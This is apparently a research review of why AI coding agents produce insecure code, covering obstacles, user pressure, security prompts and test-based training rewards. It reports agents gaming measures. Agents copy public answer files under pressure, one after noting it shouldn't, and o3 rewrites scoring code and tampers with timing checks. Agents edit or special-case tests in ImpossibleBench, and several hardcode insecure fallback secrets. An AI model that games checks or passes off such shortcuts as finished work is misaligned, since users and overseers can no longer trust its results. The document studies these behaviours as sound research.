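Vulnerabilities from fixing an error recurred more often than any other kind in the first set-up. This suggests that an obstacle makes an insecure choice more likely, but the column covers only nine tasks, so a couple of unusual tasks could account for the difference. The tasks also differed in many ways besides the obstacle.

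Across all eight set-ups, the vulnerability returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs, and in 90 of those the agent had acknowledged the risk. The agent often left a warning or comment instead of a secure solution.

A smaller study by the company DryRun Security followed Claude Code, Codex and Gemini as they built two applications one feature at a time. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports that the agents submitted 30 pull requests (proposed code changes for review), and that DryRun found at least one vulnerability in 26 of them and 143 issues in total. DryRun sells code review and used its own tool to count the issues, so the total may include some that attackers couldn't exploit.

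One of Codex's finished applications still had a "temporary" way around its token check. All three agents also hardcoded a fallback secret for signing login tokens in the game they built. A typical fallback looks like this:

```javascript
const secret = process.env.JWT_SECRET || "supersecretkey";
```

If nobody has set the environment variable, the program uses the fallback text on the right. This prevents an error, but anyone who knows or guesses the text can forge a login token for any user. Invicti, another security company, analysed about 20,000 web applications generated by language models and found "supersecretkey" in 1,182 of them. The string is probably this common because of habit, since a model that has learned to always write the fallback will do so whether or not the variable is missing.

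Other flaws that DryRun's study found had nothing to do with getting past an error. Every version of both applications included code to limit how many requests a visitor could make, but no agent had connected it, and leaving it unconnected didn't cause any errors.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone, as measured by the static analyser Semgrep. Unlike GitGuardian, the researchers don't sell a security scanner. But as with GitGuardian's comparison, the difference could come from the agents' habits, the kinds of work people give them, or both.

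### Testing whether the obstacle was the cause

The first thing to check in an agent's log is the order of events. If an obstacle led to the shortcut, the error should come first. The agent may then try or mention a secure fix, like the student who asked about bcrypt and gave up after an import error. After that, the agent weakens the protection and the error disappears. A finished repository rarely preserves this sequence, so researchers studying published code can only guess at it.

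Researchers can't tell from a log what the agent would have done without the error. An agent that reads "key not set" and then inlines the key might have inlined it anyway. Researchers could test this by giving the same model two versions of a task that differ only in the obstacle. In one, the environment variable already holds the key. In the other, the variable is empty and the key is in a secrets manager that takes several steps to set up. The difference in inlining rates would be the effect of the obstacle. If the true rates were 10% and 20%, the researchers would need about 200 independent runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

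A third version could have an obstacle unrelated to security, such as a missing package. If the agent also inlined secrets more often there, errors in general would be making it less careful. The experiment with MiniMax-2.5 was similar, but it varied whether the model could run tests, not whether a protection blocked it.

The researchers would also need to count how often the agent stops to ask for help. In the sessions that *SWE-chat* covers, agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. If the only safe response is to ask for a key and nobody is there to answer, the agent can't finish the task securely, so the task would measure whether it is willing to leave its work unfinished. If the key is available through the secrets manager, the agent can finish securely by doing the extra work.

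## What happens when users push for results or ask for security

Varying a user's wording is easier than varying an obstacle, because researchers only have to change a few sentences in the prompt. The model stays the same, so a consistent difference in its code must come from what the user wrote.

### Pushing for a higher score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, ICML 2026) studied what coding agents do when a user keeps demanding better results. The agents worked on 34 machine-learning tasks, such as predicting which Titanic passengers survived. Each agent had training data and a public evaluation file that included the correct answers, but couldn't see a second, private evaluation file. After each round, up to a limit of 30, a simulated user reported the agent's score on the public file and asked for a better one. An agent could raise that score by improving its predictions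 or by using the answers in the public file, but using the answers wouldn't improve its score on the private file.

Thirteen models tried each task three times, and they exploited the public answers in 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%). GPT-5.4 exploited them in 97% of its runs, the five Claude models in 27% on average, and Llama 3.3 70B never. Models that made better predictions on the private files also tended to exploit the answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. In about half of the rounds with an exploit, the agent copied the answers into its predictions. GPT-5.4 was also used to identify the exploits, and it agreed with most human judges on 92% of a sample. Most of its errors were exploits it missed, so the true number is probably a little higher.

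The default prompt told agents to focus on improving the score and did not forbid them to use the answers, so an agent could have taken this as permission. The main experiment also had no group without pressure, so the 30% is not a measure of what pressure does. For that, the researchers varied the user's tone in a smaller experiment, in which four models tried three tasks once each:

| User's tone | Example | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
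|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | "Please try another clean improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.7 |
| Firm | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.2 |
| Urgent | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Hostile, with swearing | "Fix the god[damn] workspace immediately." | 5 of 12 | 12.2 |

A difference in exploits as large as the one between polite and urgent messages would rarely arise by chance, but the difference between urgent and hostile messages easily could, so hostility may not reduce exploits. Even the polite user asked for a higher score every round, so the experiment compares degrees of pressure and has no condition without it.

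An explicit rule made more difference than tone. With the urgent messages, all 12 runs eventually exploited the answers. That fell to 9 of 12 when the prompt described the public file as a held-out test, not to be used for training or tuning, and to 1 of 12 when the prompt also banned using the answers for direct prediction.

In one run with the milder wording, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it shouldn't train on the answers, then copied them into its submission. Its public score was perfect, but its private score was 0.01 out of 1. In another run with the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed using the answers, then reread the instruction and went back to ordinary methods.

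Chen and colleagues counted misused answers, not vulnerabilities. Copying an answer file is a more obvious shortcut than leaving out a security check, and an agent that does one under pressure might not do the other.

### Pressure and vulnerabilities

There seem to be no published experiments that vary a deadline, or add a demand to "just make it work", and then count vulnerabilities in the code. In the closest experiment on repeated failure, MiniMax-2.5 repaired its code until the tests passed, and the code became easier to attack. In other experiments, models revised the same code many times, as they might for a user who is never satisfied.

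Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of C and Java code in which static analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times in a row, with no person correcting it between rounds. The researchers repeated this with four kinds of request and checked all 400 resulting programs with static analysers and by hand:

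| Request in every round | Vulnerabilities found | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" the code | 67 | 14 |
| Make the code more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first revisions and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Some increase was inevitable because the starting code had no known vulnerabilities. Requests for features also made the programs larger, which gave the model more places to make mistakes.

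The requests for faster code are more informative, because some of them led the model to remove existing protections. In one case, the model's first round of changes deleted the checks that kept a program within its allocated memory. When given a vague request to improve a database function, the model had simplified the query by the second round and stopped separating users' text from the command. In both cases, the model made the code insecure while working on something else the user wanted, although the user never told it to hurry.

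The model introduced vulnerabilities even when users asked it to make the code more secure. Only 27% of the rounds with such requests left the code with fewer vulnerabilities, and most of those were early on. Later, the model often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions or added layers of protection that didn't work together.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker version of this pattern. After ten rounds of revision by GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 programs had more vulnerabilities than at the start. When the prompts asked for stronger security, 28.6% still got worse. GPT-4o is now old, and current models may preserve protections better.

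*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) tested a newer model, GPT-5, in the coding tool Aider. GPT-5 wrote code that was both functional and secure 53% of the time when it received the whole task at once, but only 25.7% of the time when the user expanded the task over several messages. The rate also falls when code stops working, so some of the drop may be unrelated to security.

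These experiments don't separate pressure from the other effects of a long conversation. Each round adds code, gives the model more text to process and creates another chance to break something. A better experiment would use the same number of rounds in every conversation and vary only whether the messages were neutral or urgent.

Pressure might also make code less secure indirectly, because users in a hurry may write worse prompts. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that models wrote vulnerable code more often as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent. But in Deng and colleagues' experiment, detailed technical instructions made vulnerabilities more common, perhaps because the detail led the agents back to the original insecure design.

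### Adding one sentence about security

The evidence on asking for security is much stronger. Wu and colleagues reran four of their six models on all 450 LSCBench tasks, with one added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The sentence didn't specify which vulnerability to look for or how to prevent it.

| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed both | Working solutions that were vulnerable |
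|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

For GPT-5.6-Sol, the number of tasks with code that was both functional and secure rose from 111 to 208. The number with working but vulnerable code fell from 290 to 186, so the sentence removed about a third of the cases in which a user would have accepted insecure code. This model's functionality fell by only 1.5 points, and two of the others finished slightly more tasks. Evidently, these agents could have written secure code much more often with little loss of functionality.

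DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain of 1.1 points is only five tasks, which could be chance. The audit of its earlier failures found gaps in basic defensive programming, which a general reminder can't fill. Testing Kimi-K3 as well would have been useful, since it tended to do only what the specification stated. If that habit was the main reason its code was insecure, adding security to the request should have helped it a great deal.

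The reminder also worked better for some weaknesses than others. GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max passed both sets of tests on about half of the tasks involving memory safety, file paths or deserialisation. They still almost never passed when the code had to withhold sensitive data or refuse to contact certain addresses. Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that models lack knowledge of secure coding. That is plausible for some tasks, but those involving sensitive data or forbidden addresses also depend on rules that the specification leaves out.

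A similar sentence also made an agent less likely to copy insecure code from a repository. In the C and C++ experiments in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asking GPT-5.6 Sol to follow security best practices raised its rate of secure code from 42% to 68% when related code was insecure, and from 91% to 100% when related code was secure. The model could therefore do every task securely when it had secure code to follow, but it still copied some insecure code.

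### Why some experiments found smaller gains

The results on SusVibes look much less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of giving Claude 4 Sonnet more help in the SWE-agent framework. In one, the agent read a list of weakness types and chose the relevant ones before writing code. In the other, the researchers told it which type of weakness the task involved.

| Prompt | Passed functional tests | Passed both | Working solutions that were vulnerable |
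|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

The gains in the third column are only five or six tasks out of 186, but Zhao and colleagues were adding guidance to the standard SusVibes prompt, which already includes a general security reminder. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of adding a reminder in the first place. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from mentioning security at all.

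The difference between models probably matters too. Claude 4 Sonnet is much older than the models that Wu and colleagues reran. Nobody in this comparison ran Claude 4 Sonnet without a reminder, so the reminder may have helped or had no effect. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, notes that a general reminder in BaxBench helped reasoning models but not others.

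The extra guidance may also have distracted the agent from the task. When Claude 4 Sonnet chose the weaknesses itself, it listed an average of seven per task, although most tasks had only one. Some solutions that had been secure became incorrect. Identifying the right weakness seems to help, but the agent often still wrote vulnerable code. Its list included the right weakness for about two thirds of the secure solutions and for 56% of those that worked but were vulnerable.

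*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared BaxBench prompts that included a set of security requirements with prompts that didn't mention security. When a model wrote the code directly, 86% of working solutions resisted every attack with the requirements, compared with 65% without them. But the number of secure, working solutions rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. The figures imply that working solutions fell from 26 to 21, so the vulnerable share fell largely because some programs no longer worked.

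When an agent wrote the code, the requirements again lowered the share of working solutions that were vulnerable, but the number of solutions that were both functional and secure fell slightly, from 16 to 15 in one framework and from 18 to 16 in the other. With so few tasks, these differences could be chance. A lower vulnerable share is an improvement in LSCBench, where functionality hardly changed, but less of one here, because fewer solutions worked.

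Detailed requirements can also change what an agent builds. Andročec had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. With the paragraph, automatic scanners reported about 35% fewer problems per application, and the improvement was about the same for both agents. Serious problems in the agents' own code fell by nearly half. However, the agents also declared about twice as many software packages when given the requirements, so the scanners found more known vulnerabilities in packages the agents chose.

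The paragraph was the same for every application, including a page that only greeted visitors by name. It required protected sessions and hashed passwords, and agents often added logins to applications that had no user accounts. It also named specific methods, such as bcrypt for passwords and environment variables for secrets, so it gave agents technical knowledge as well as a reminder to write secure code. The scanners' reports were not confirmed vulnerabilities. The researcher checked that the applications started, but not that every feature worked.

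The paragraph increased Claude Code's median time per application from 180 to 350 seconds, and Codex's from 129 to 168. This is some evidence that secure code takes more work, although part of the extra time went into unnecessary features.

Some experiments on security prompts found no improvement. *CodeAssay* (2026) tested seven models on 185 tasks and found no consistent change in warnings from static analysers. The code changed in length and structure, though, and the two analysers may have missed some differences in security. Asking for secure code didn't help with integer overflows either. A general request seems to work best when the model already knows a defence and can tell that the code needs it.

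### Recognising a vulnerability afterwards

Agents often recognise vulnerabilities in code they have just written. Sun and colleagues tested this with programs that GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had written in C and C++ projects with insecure related code, using only programs that an attack could crash. They continued the original conversation by asking the agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. They counted an answer only if it identified the specific vulnerability that the attack had used.

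The agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average, from 64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But they rarely mentioned it without being asked. For 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, Claude Opus 5.5 said in its final message to the user that the vulnerability might be present. GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The agents did not necessarily know their code was insecure when they handed it over, because the review question changed the task. While writing, the agent had to find the right functions, match the surrounding code and get the project to compile. During the review, it had a finished piece of code and a question suggesting that something might be wrong with it. Similarly, a writer can miss a spelling mistake while drafting and catch it while proofreading, even though they knew the correct spelling all along.

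A model can also have the information needed to recognise a flaw without using it as it writes. Its output depends on the whole conversation, so asking about bugs makes it much more likely to write about bugs. The 69.9% is good evidence that the agents had the relevant knowledge in most of these cases, but we can learn little from it about whether that knowledge affected the code when they wrote it, or about weaknesses unrelated to memory safety. The agents should also review secure versions of the same code as a control, because an agent that suspects a memory error everywhere will sometimes be right.

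In separate copies of the conversations, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agent said it had followed other code in the project that had a similar vulnerability. There is independent evidence for this explanation, because changing the related code changed how secure the agents' code was. The agents' answers alone would be weaker evidence, since they came after the fact and people in the password experiments were often wrong about the reasons for their own security choices.

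What an agent writes before or while coding is better evidence that it was aware of a risk. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes models that labelled their own code as they wrote it, in one case with the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" Some of Deng and colleagues' agents also acknowledged a risk and left it in the code, though they may have been trying to warn the user rather than hide a shortcut. It is harder to interpret cases where an agent doesn't mention a risk, because agents don't write down everything that influences their code.

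### What the reminders imply about the causes

Wu and colleagues' one-sentence request for security contained no technical information, so lack of knowledge can't explain the failures it fixed. Those failures made up about a third of GPT-5.6-Sol's working but vulnerable solutions. The remaining failures are not all due to lack of knowledge either. An agent could miss a rule that nobody stated, make a mistake while adding a defence it knew about, or copy insecure code despite the request.

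The most natural explanation for the improvement is that the agents hadn't been considering security. This fits the experiments in which people stored passwords as plain text until someone asked them not to. It also fits Sun and colleagues' results, where the agent usually identified the vulnerability when asked about bugs.

But a reminder would also help if the agent had been knowingly taking the easier route, because it makes security part of the task as well as drawing attention to it. An agent that had noticed a danger and ignored it as outside the request would now have a reason to deal with it. In the public-score study, an explicit ban cut exploits from 12 runs to 1, and forgetting where the answers came from is not a plausible explanation for why the agents had copied them.

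Researchers could try to separate these two causes by comparing a prompt that only supplies relevant facts, such as that strangers will be able to upload files to the application, with one that also requires secure code. If the facts alone improved the code as much as the explicit requirement, the agents had probably overlooked the danger. If only the requirement helped, they may have noticed the danger and decided that it wasn't their job to address it. Researchers would still need to check the agents' logs, since an agent might fail to connect the facts with the vulnerability.

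The reminder results are the least informative about gaming because LSCBench hides its tests, so agents can't tailor their code to them. In the public-score study, agents did game a measure they could see, and they did so sooner when the user pushed harder. To find out whether this also makes their code less secure, researchers would have to let agents see the functional tests, vary the pressure to pass them, and attack the finished programs.

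## Whether rewards for passing tests reinforce insecure code

Rewarding a model for passing tests could leave its insecure coding habits unchanged or strengthen them. It could also teach the model something that changes how it behaves outside programming. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A small mathematical model helps show when a reward would strengthen a habit rather than leave it unchanged.

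### A model with two solutions

Suppose that a model in training can solve a task in only two ways, one secure and one insecure. It picks the secure solution with probability p. The secure solution passes the functional tests with probability q_s, and the insecure one with probability q_i. After each round of attempts, training multiplies the probability of each solution by exp(η × its pass rate), then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. The number η sets the size of each update. The rescaling cancels out in the odds of the secure solution, p/(1 − p), so each update has a simple effect:

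new odds = old odds × exp(η(q_s − q_i))

If the two pass rates are equal, the odds don't change, however common the insecure solution is. Suppose that three of ten attempts are secure and seven are insecure. The insecure attempts receive more reward in total because there are more of them, but both solutions' probabilities grow by the same factor, and the rescaling undoes the growth. Chance can still shift the share in a particular training run because each update uses a limited number of attempts, but the expected shift is zero.

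If q_s is 0.8, q_i is 0.9 and η is 1, each update multiplies the odds of secure code by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905. A model that starts with a 30% secure share has odds of 0.43. After 20 updates, its odds are 0.43 × exp(−2), or about 0.058, which is a secure share of about 5.5%.

| Secure solution passes | Insecure solution passes | Secure share after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
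| 89% | 90% | 26% |
| 80% | 90% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 76% |

A one-point gap takes 200 updates to have the effect that a ten-point gap has in 20, so a small gap can matter if training is long enough.

This calculation leaves out the fact that real training also changes weights the model uses for every task. Many programming tasks have no security requirement, and short, direct code may pass the tests more often on them. A model that learns to write short, direct code on those tasks may also write it on tasks that need a security check.

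### What could make secure code fail more often

Secure code can fail a functional test by rejecting input that the test uses. Suppose a test registers a user with the password "abc" and then logs in. A program that requires at least twelve characters rejects the password and fails, while a program that accepts any password passes.

Secure code could also earn less reward when it takes more steps to write. If the insecure version passes 90% of the time, and the secure version needs five more steps that each work 98% of the time, the secure version passes about 81% of the time. The agent may also reach a limit on length or turns halfway through the longer version and get no reward for it.

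The gap is largest when the agent can't finish the task securely. For example, an agent might be trained on the shop's payment task on a machine that can't reach the secrets manager but has a test key in an old settings file. If the agent asks for access, nobody is there to answer. Every secure attempt fails, so q_s is zero. If q_i is 0.9 and η is 1, the secure share falls from 30% to below 0.5% in five updates.

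Secure code sometimes passes tests more often than insecure code. A database query with the visitor's text pasted into it breaks on the name O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the text early, while a query that sends the name separately works. A functional test that includes the name O'Brien therefore rewards the secure version, even if the test's author wasn't thinking about attackers.

It isn't clear how large the gap usually is. The one-sentence security reminder barely lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's functional pass rate, which suggests that q_s is close to q_i for that model. But in *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop when they trained Qwen 3.5 35B. In one of their methods, a copy of the model that had read hints about each task's vulnerability guided a copy that hadn't. This made the code more secure but lowered functional pass rates on both benchmarks, apparently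 because the hints sometimes distracted the model from the feature itself.

Neither result measures the gap directly, because each compares a model's overall scores under two conditions. To measure it directly, researchers would sort many attempts at the same task into secure and insecure, then compare how often each group passed the functional tests. For short programs, they could use the 100 programs per task that Santos de Moura and colleagues collected.

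### Training on functional tests alone

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether the reward strengthens insecure habits. Their method, REAL, rewards both working code and secure code. For comparison, they also trained the same models on functional tests alone, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed, with a penalty if it didn't run.

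They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and two sets of tasks. SafeSQL contains database tasks prone to SQL injection, and SecCodePLT+ covers a wider range of weaknesses. The table shows scores on held-out tasks before and after training on functional tests alone. The last column follows from the passing and joint rates they report.

| Tasks and model size | Passed functional tests | No vulnerability detected | Working programs that were vulnerable |
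|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL, 0.5 billion | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 51% → 97% |
| SafeSQL, 3 billion | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 55% → 93% |
| SafeSQL, 7 billion | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 9% → 96% |
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5 billion | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 71% → 88% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3 billion | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 61% → 73% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7 billion | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 63% → 63% |

Training with the functional reward made the largest model much more likely to write insecure queries on SafeSQL. Before training, 5 of its 55 working programs were vulnerable, and afterwards 71 of 74 were.

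On SecCodePLT+, the smaller models also got worse, but the share of the largest model's working programs that were vulnerable did not change. The reward still increased the amount of insecure working code, because the model solved many more tasks. Out of 164 programs, the number that were both functional and secure rose from 18 to 47, and the number that worked but were vulnerable rose from 31 to 81.

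The middle column is less informative than the last one, because some of the "secure" code before training was probably just broken.

The two-solution model doesn't easily explain the collapse on SafeSQL. Before training, 50 of the largest model's 75 secure programs passed their tests, compared with 5 of its 10 insecure ones. The numbers are small and come from different tasks, but there is no sign in them that secure code was at a disadvantage. It wasn't at much of a disadvantage by the end of training either. When the reward also covered security, the same model solved 73 of the 85 tasks without a detected vulnerability, while the version trained on functional tests alone solved 74.

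The pass rates for secure and insecure queries may have changed during training. SafeSQL tasks ask for queries with several conditions. To write one securely, the program has to supply a list with one value for each placeholder in the query, and Python's database library raises an error if the counts don't match. Pasting the values directly into the query text avoids that error. If the model learned to write working pasted queries sooner than secure ones, the reward would have favored them early, and the model would then have had more practice with them. Yao and colleagues could test this by measuring both pass rates at several points during training.

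The researchers built the static analyser that produced their security scores. They designed it to catch as many vulnerabilities as possible, so it probably raises some false alarms, and they didn't test the programs by attacking them. The models were small and were trained on a few hundred tasks of the same kind as those in the test. Database queries would be a tiny part of a large company's training mixture, so the effect might be much weaker there. It was already weaker on the more varied SecCodePLT+ tasks.

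In a similar experiment, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, found that training without a reward for security barely changed how often a model wrote safe code. Their method, SecCoderX, trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one reward for secure code and another for preserving functionality. Before training, 47.6% of the model's programs were safe. Training with the full reward raised the share to 54.0%, while training without the security reward raised it only to 48.1%.

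This is weak evidence that functional rewards are harmless, because the functionality reward compared the length and structure of new code with code the model had written before training, and didn't run any tests. Rewarding that similarity should keep the model's code about as secure as it was before.

Other studies of rewards for secure code usually don't include a comparison with a model rewarded only for passing functional tests. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, trained models with six rewards, all of which included a security score. Their experiment can show which security score works best, but not the effect of rewarding functional tests alone.

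### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

Researchers can also study this question through ordinary bugs. A program with a bug that the tests miss gets the same reward as a correct program, and so does an insecure program when the tests don't check for its vulnerability. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what happens when models train on tests that miss bugs.

The experiment used MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Another project had written about 105 extra tests per problem, and many wrong programs that pass the original tests fail these. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests, using the same 250 problems and settings for 400 updates. Each group had five runs with different random seeds. Zhang repeated the experiment with models from two other families and registered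 the main analyses in advance, which prevents a researcher from picking the analysis with the most striking result.

The weak tests did little harm on average. On problems that neither group had trained on, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat anything under 1.5 points as negligible. But the weak tests inflated the training score by about 8 points, so someone who watched only that score would have overestimated the model.

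Zhang checked all 2,821 programs from the main model that earned rewards by passing the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% contained real bugs. But the model had made the same mistakes before training. From the first training steps onward, the share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. Training for twice as long didn't change this.

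The two-solution model predicts this result. A wrong program that always passes the weak tests earns the same reward as a correct program, so training favors neither, and the mistake persists without becoming more common.

One likely reason insecure queries took over in Yao and colleagues' experiment is that pasting text into a query works on every database task, so even a slight advantage can build up over hundreds of tasks. In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, most of the bugs were specific to particular problems, and getting one problem wrong doesn't help with the next.

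Zhang's result may not hold for larger systems. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they wrote short functions rather than changing whole projects. An average can also hide damage to particular tasks. The first model family improved less on the kinds of problems where weak tests accept wrong programs, though the other two families didn't clearly show this pattern. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which other researchers deliberately added consistent errors to the reward. The results ranged from stalled learning to collapse.

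Even so, there is strong evidence that test-passing rewards fail to remove insecure habits, because they can't penalise vulnerabilities that the tests don't detect. Zhang saw the equivalent with ordinary bugs, and the largest Qwen model's working code on SecCodePLT+ was exactly as vulnerable after training as before. Such a reward could remove an insecure habit only by accident, as when a test happens to include a name like O'Brien, whose apostrophe can break an SQL query built by joining strings.

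### Reward hacking in large training runs

Outsiders can't train the most capable models, but they can look for signs that training has taught a model to pursue a high score. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes several in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 sometimes looked up the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and submitted it as its own. In other cases it tampered with how its running time was measured, or changed the scoring code so that any answer got full marks.

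METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. In the research tasks, the model could read the whole scoring function, which made cheating easier and may have led the model to think of it.

The model didn't seem to have misunderstood its instructions. After it planned one of these hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions did little to prevent the behavior. According to figures from METR in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs on one task with the original prompt, and in 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the three-run difference could be chance.

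This is only indirect evidence about training, because METR's tasks give the model no reward. METR infers that the model learned to cheat during training, on similar tasks where cheating was rewarded.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) offers more informative evidence because it compares models before and after training. It used four pairs of publicly available models. In each pair, the second model was produced from the first by reinforcement learning for reasoning, combined in one case with another training method. The models were placed in eight situations where an unintended action would score well. In one, a programming problem came with a test that expected a wrong answer, and the model could pass the test or submit nothing. In another, a file describing one of several tasks was empty, and the model could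 report this or invent an answer.

The trained model took the unintended action more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming situations and 43% in the others. The training included programming problems, which fits the idea that the models learned the behavior there. But some untrained models couldn't get far enough in the harder situations to cheat, so part of the increase may come from greater ability rather than a greater inclination to cheat.

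*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines why a trained model does what its reward favors. The researchers, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, studied versions of o3 that had no safety training and were saved partway through a training run aimed only at improving its abilities. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader, the program that scores the model's answers, rewards finishing the task, and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership prefers.

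Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the difference between 87% and 9%. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, much more than the early version's did. The researchers call this dependence reward-seeking. The trend also appeared when the documents were about harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

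A model can be mistaken about what its grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognise a safety evaluation but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction, even a dangerous one. A coding agent might similarly conclude that only the functional tests count, regardless of what the user cares about.

Højmark and colleagues' method would suit a study of security well. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader attacks the finished program, and another on documents in which the grader runs only functional tests. They could then give both copies the same ordinary requests and try to attack the code each one writes. If the second copy's code were much less secure, beliefs about the grader would be a cause of insecure code. The promise experiment shows only that such beliefs can change a different kind of behavior, in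 a model that no customer used.

### Why gaming tests differs from neglecting security

Rewarding an agent for passing tests can favor programs that game those tests. Suppose a task is so hard that honest attempts always fail, while a hack passes 90% of the time. In the two-solution model, an agent that starts out trying the hack on 1% of attempts uses it on 99% after ten updates. An insecure program, unlike a hack, usually does what the user asked, at least on ordinary inputs. It has no such advantage in training if a secure program passes the tests just as often.

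*ImpossibleBench* measures how often coding agents game tests that they cannot pass honestly. It changes the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification and tells agents that the specification takes priority, so any agent that passes has disobeyed that instruction. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on real repositories, but only 2.9% in a set of short problems. Agents edited the tests, wrote special cases for the expected answers, or made the program behave differently the second time it was called.

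When the designers hid the tests, agents almost stopped gaming them. Hiding tests doesn't have that effect on insecure code. Agents couldn't see the LSCBench tests either, yet most of their working code was vulnerable.

| | Gaming the tests | Neglecting security |
|---|---|---|
| On ordinary inputs | The program often fails the user's request | The program usually works |
| With hidden tests | Almost stops | Remains common |
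| With more functional tests | More of it is caught | Most of it still passes |
| Among people | Rare on METR's tasks | Common unless someone asks for security |

The last row helps identify the causes. METR paid people for good scores on the same tasks and knows of only one who cheated the way models did, whereas participants in the password studies often neglected security. A model that imitates human programmers would therefore neglect security often and game tests rarely, so reinforcement learning is a more natural explanation for gaming tests than for neglecting security.

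Gaming tests and neglecting security also don't always appear together. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Yet that model's working code on LSCBench was vulnerable no more often than the other models' code, and it improved the most when the prompt asked for security. If both behaviors came from the same disposition, the model that cheated most should have been among the least secure, though one model isn't enough to settle the question.

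Some behavior falls between the two. In Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, an engineer who trains coding agents describes some that guess which tests the evaluation will run, write a few easy tests of their own, and stop once these pass. They don't tamper with anything or fake an answer, but they leave edge cases unchecked. An agent that treats its work as finished when tests pass will rarely consider how someone might attack the code.

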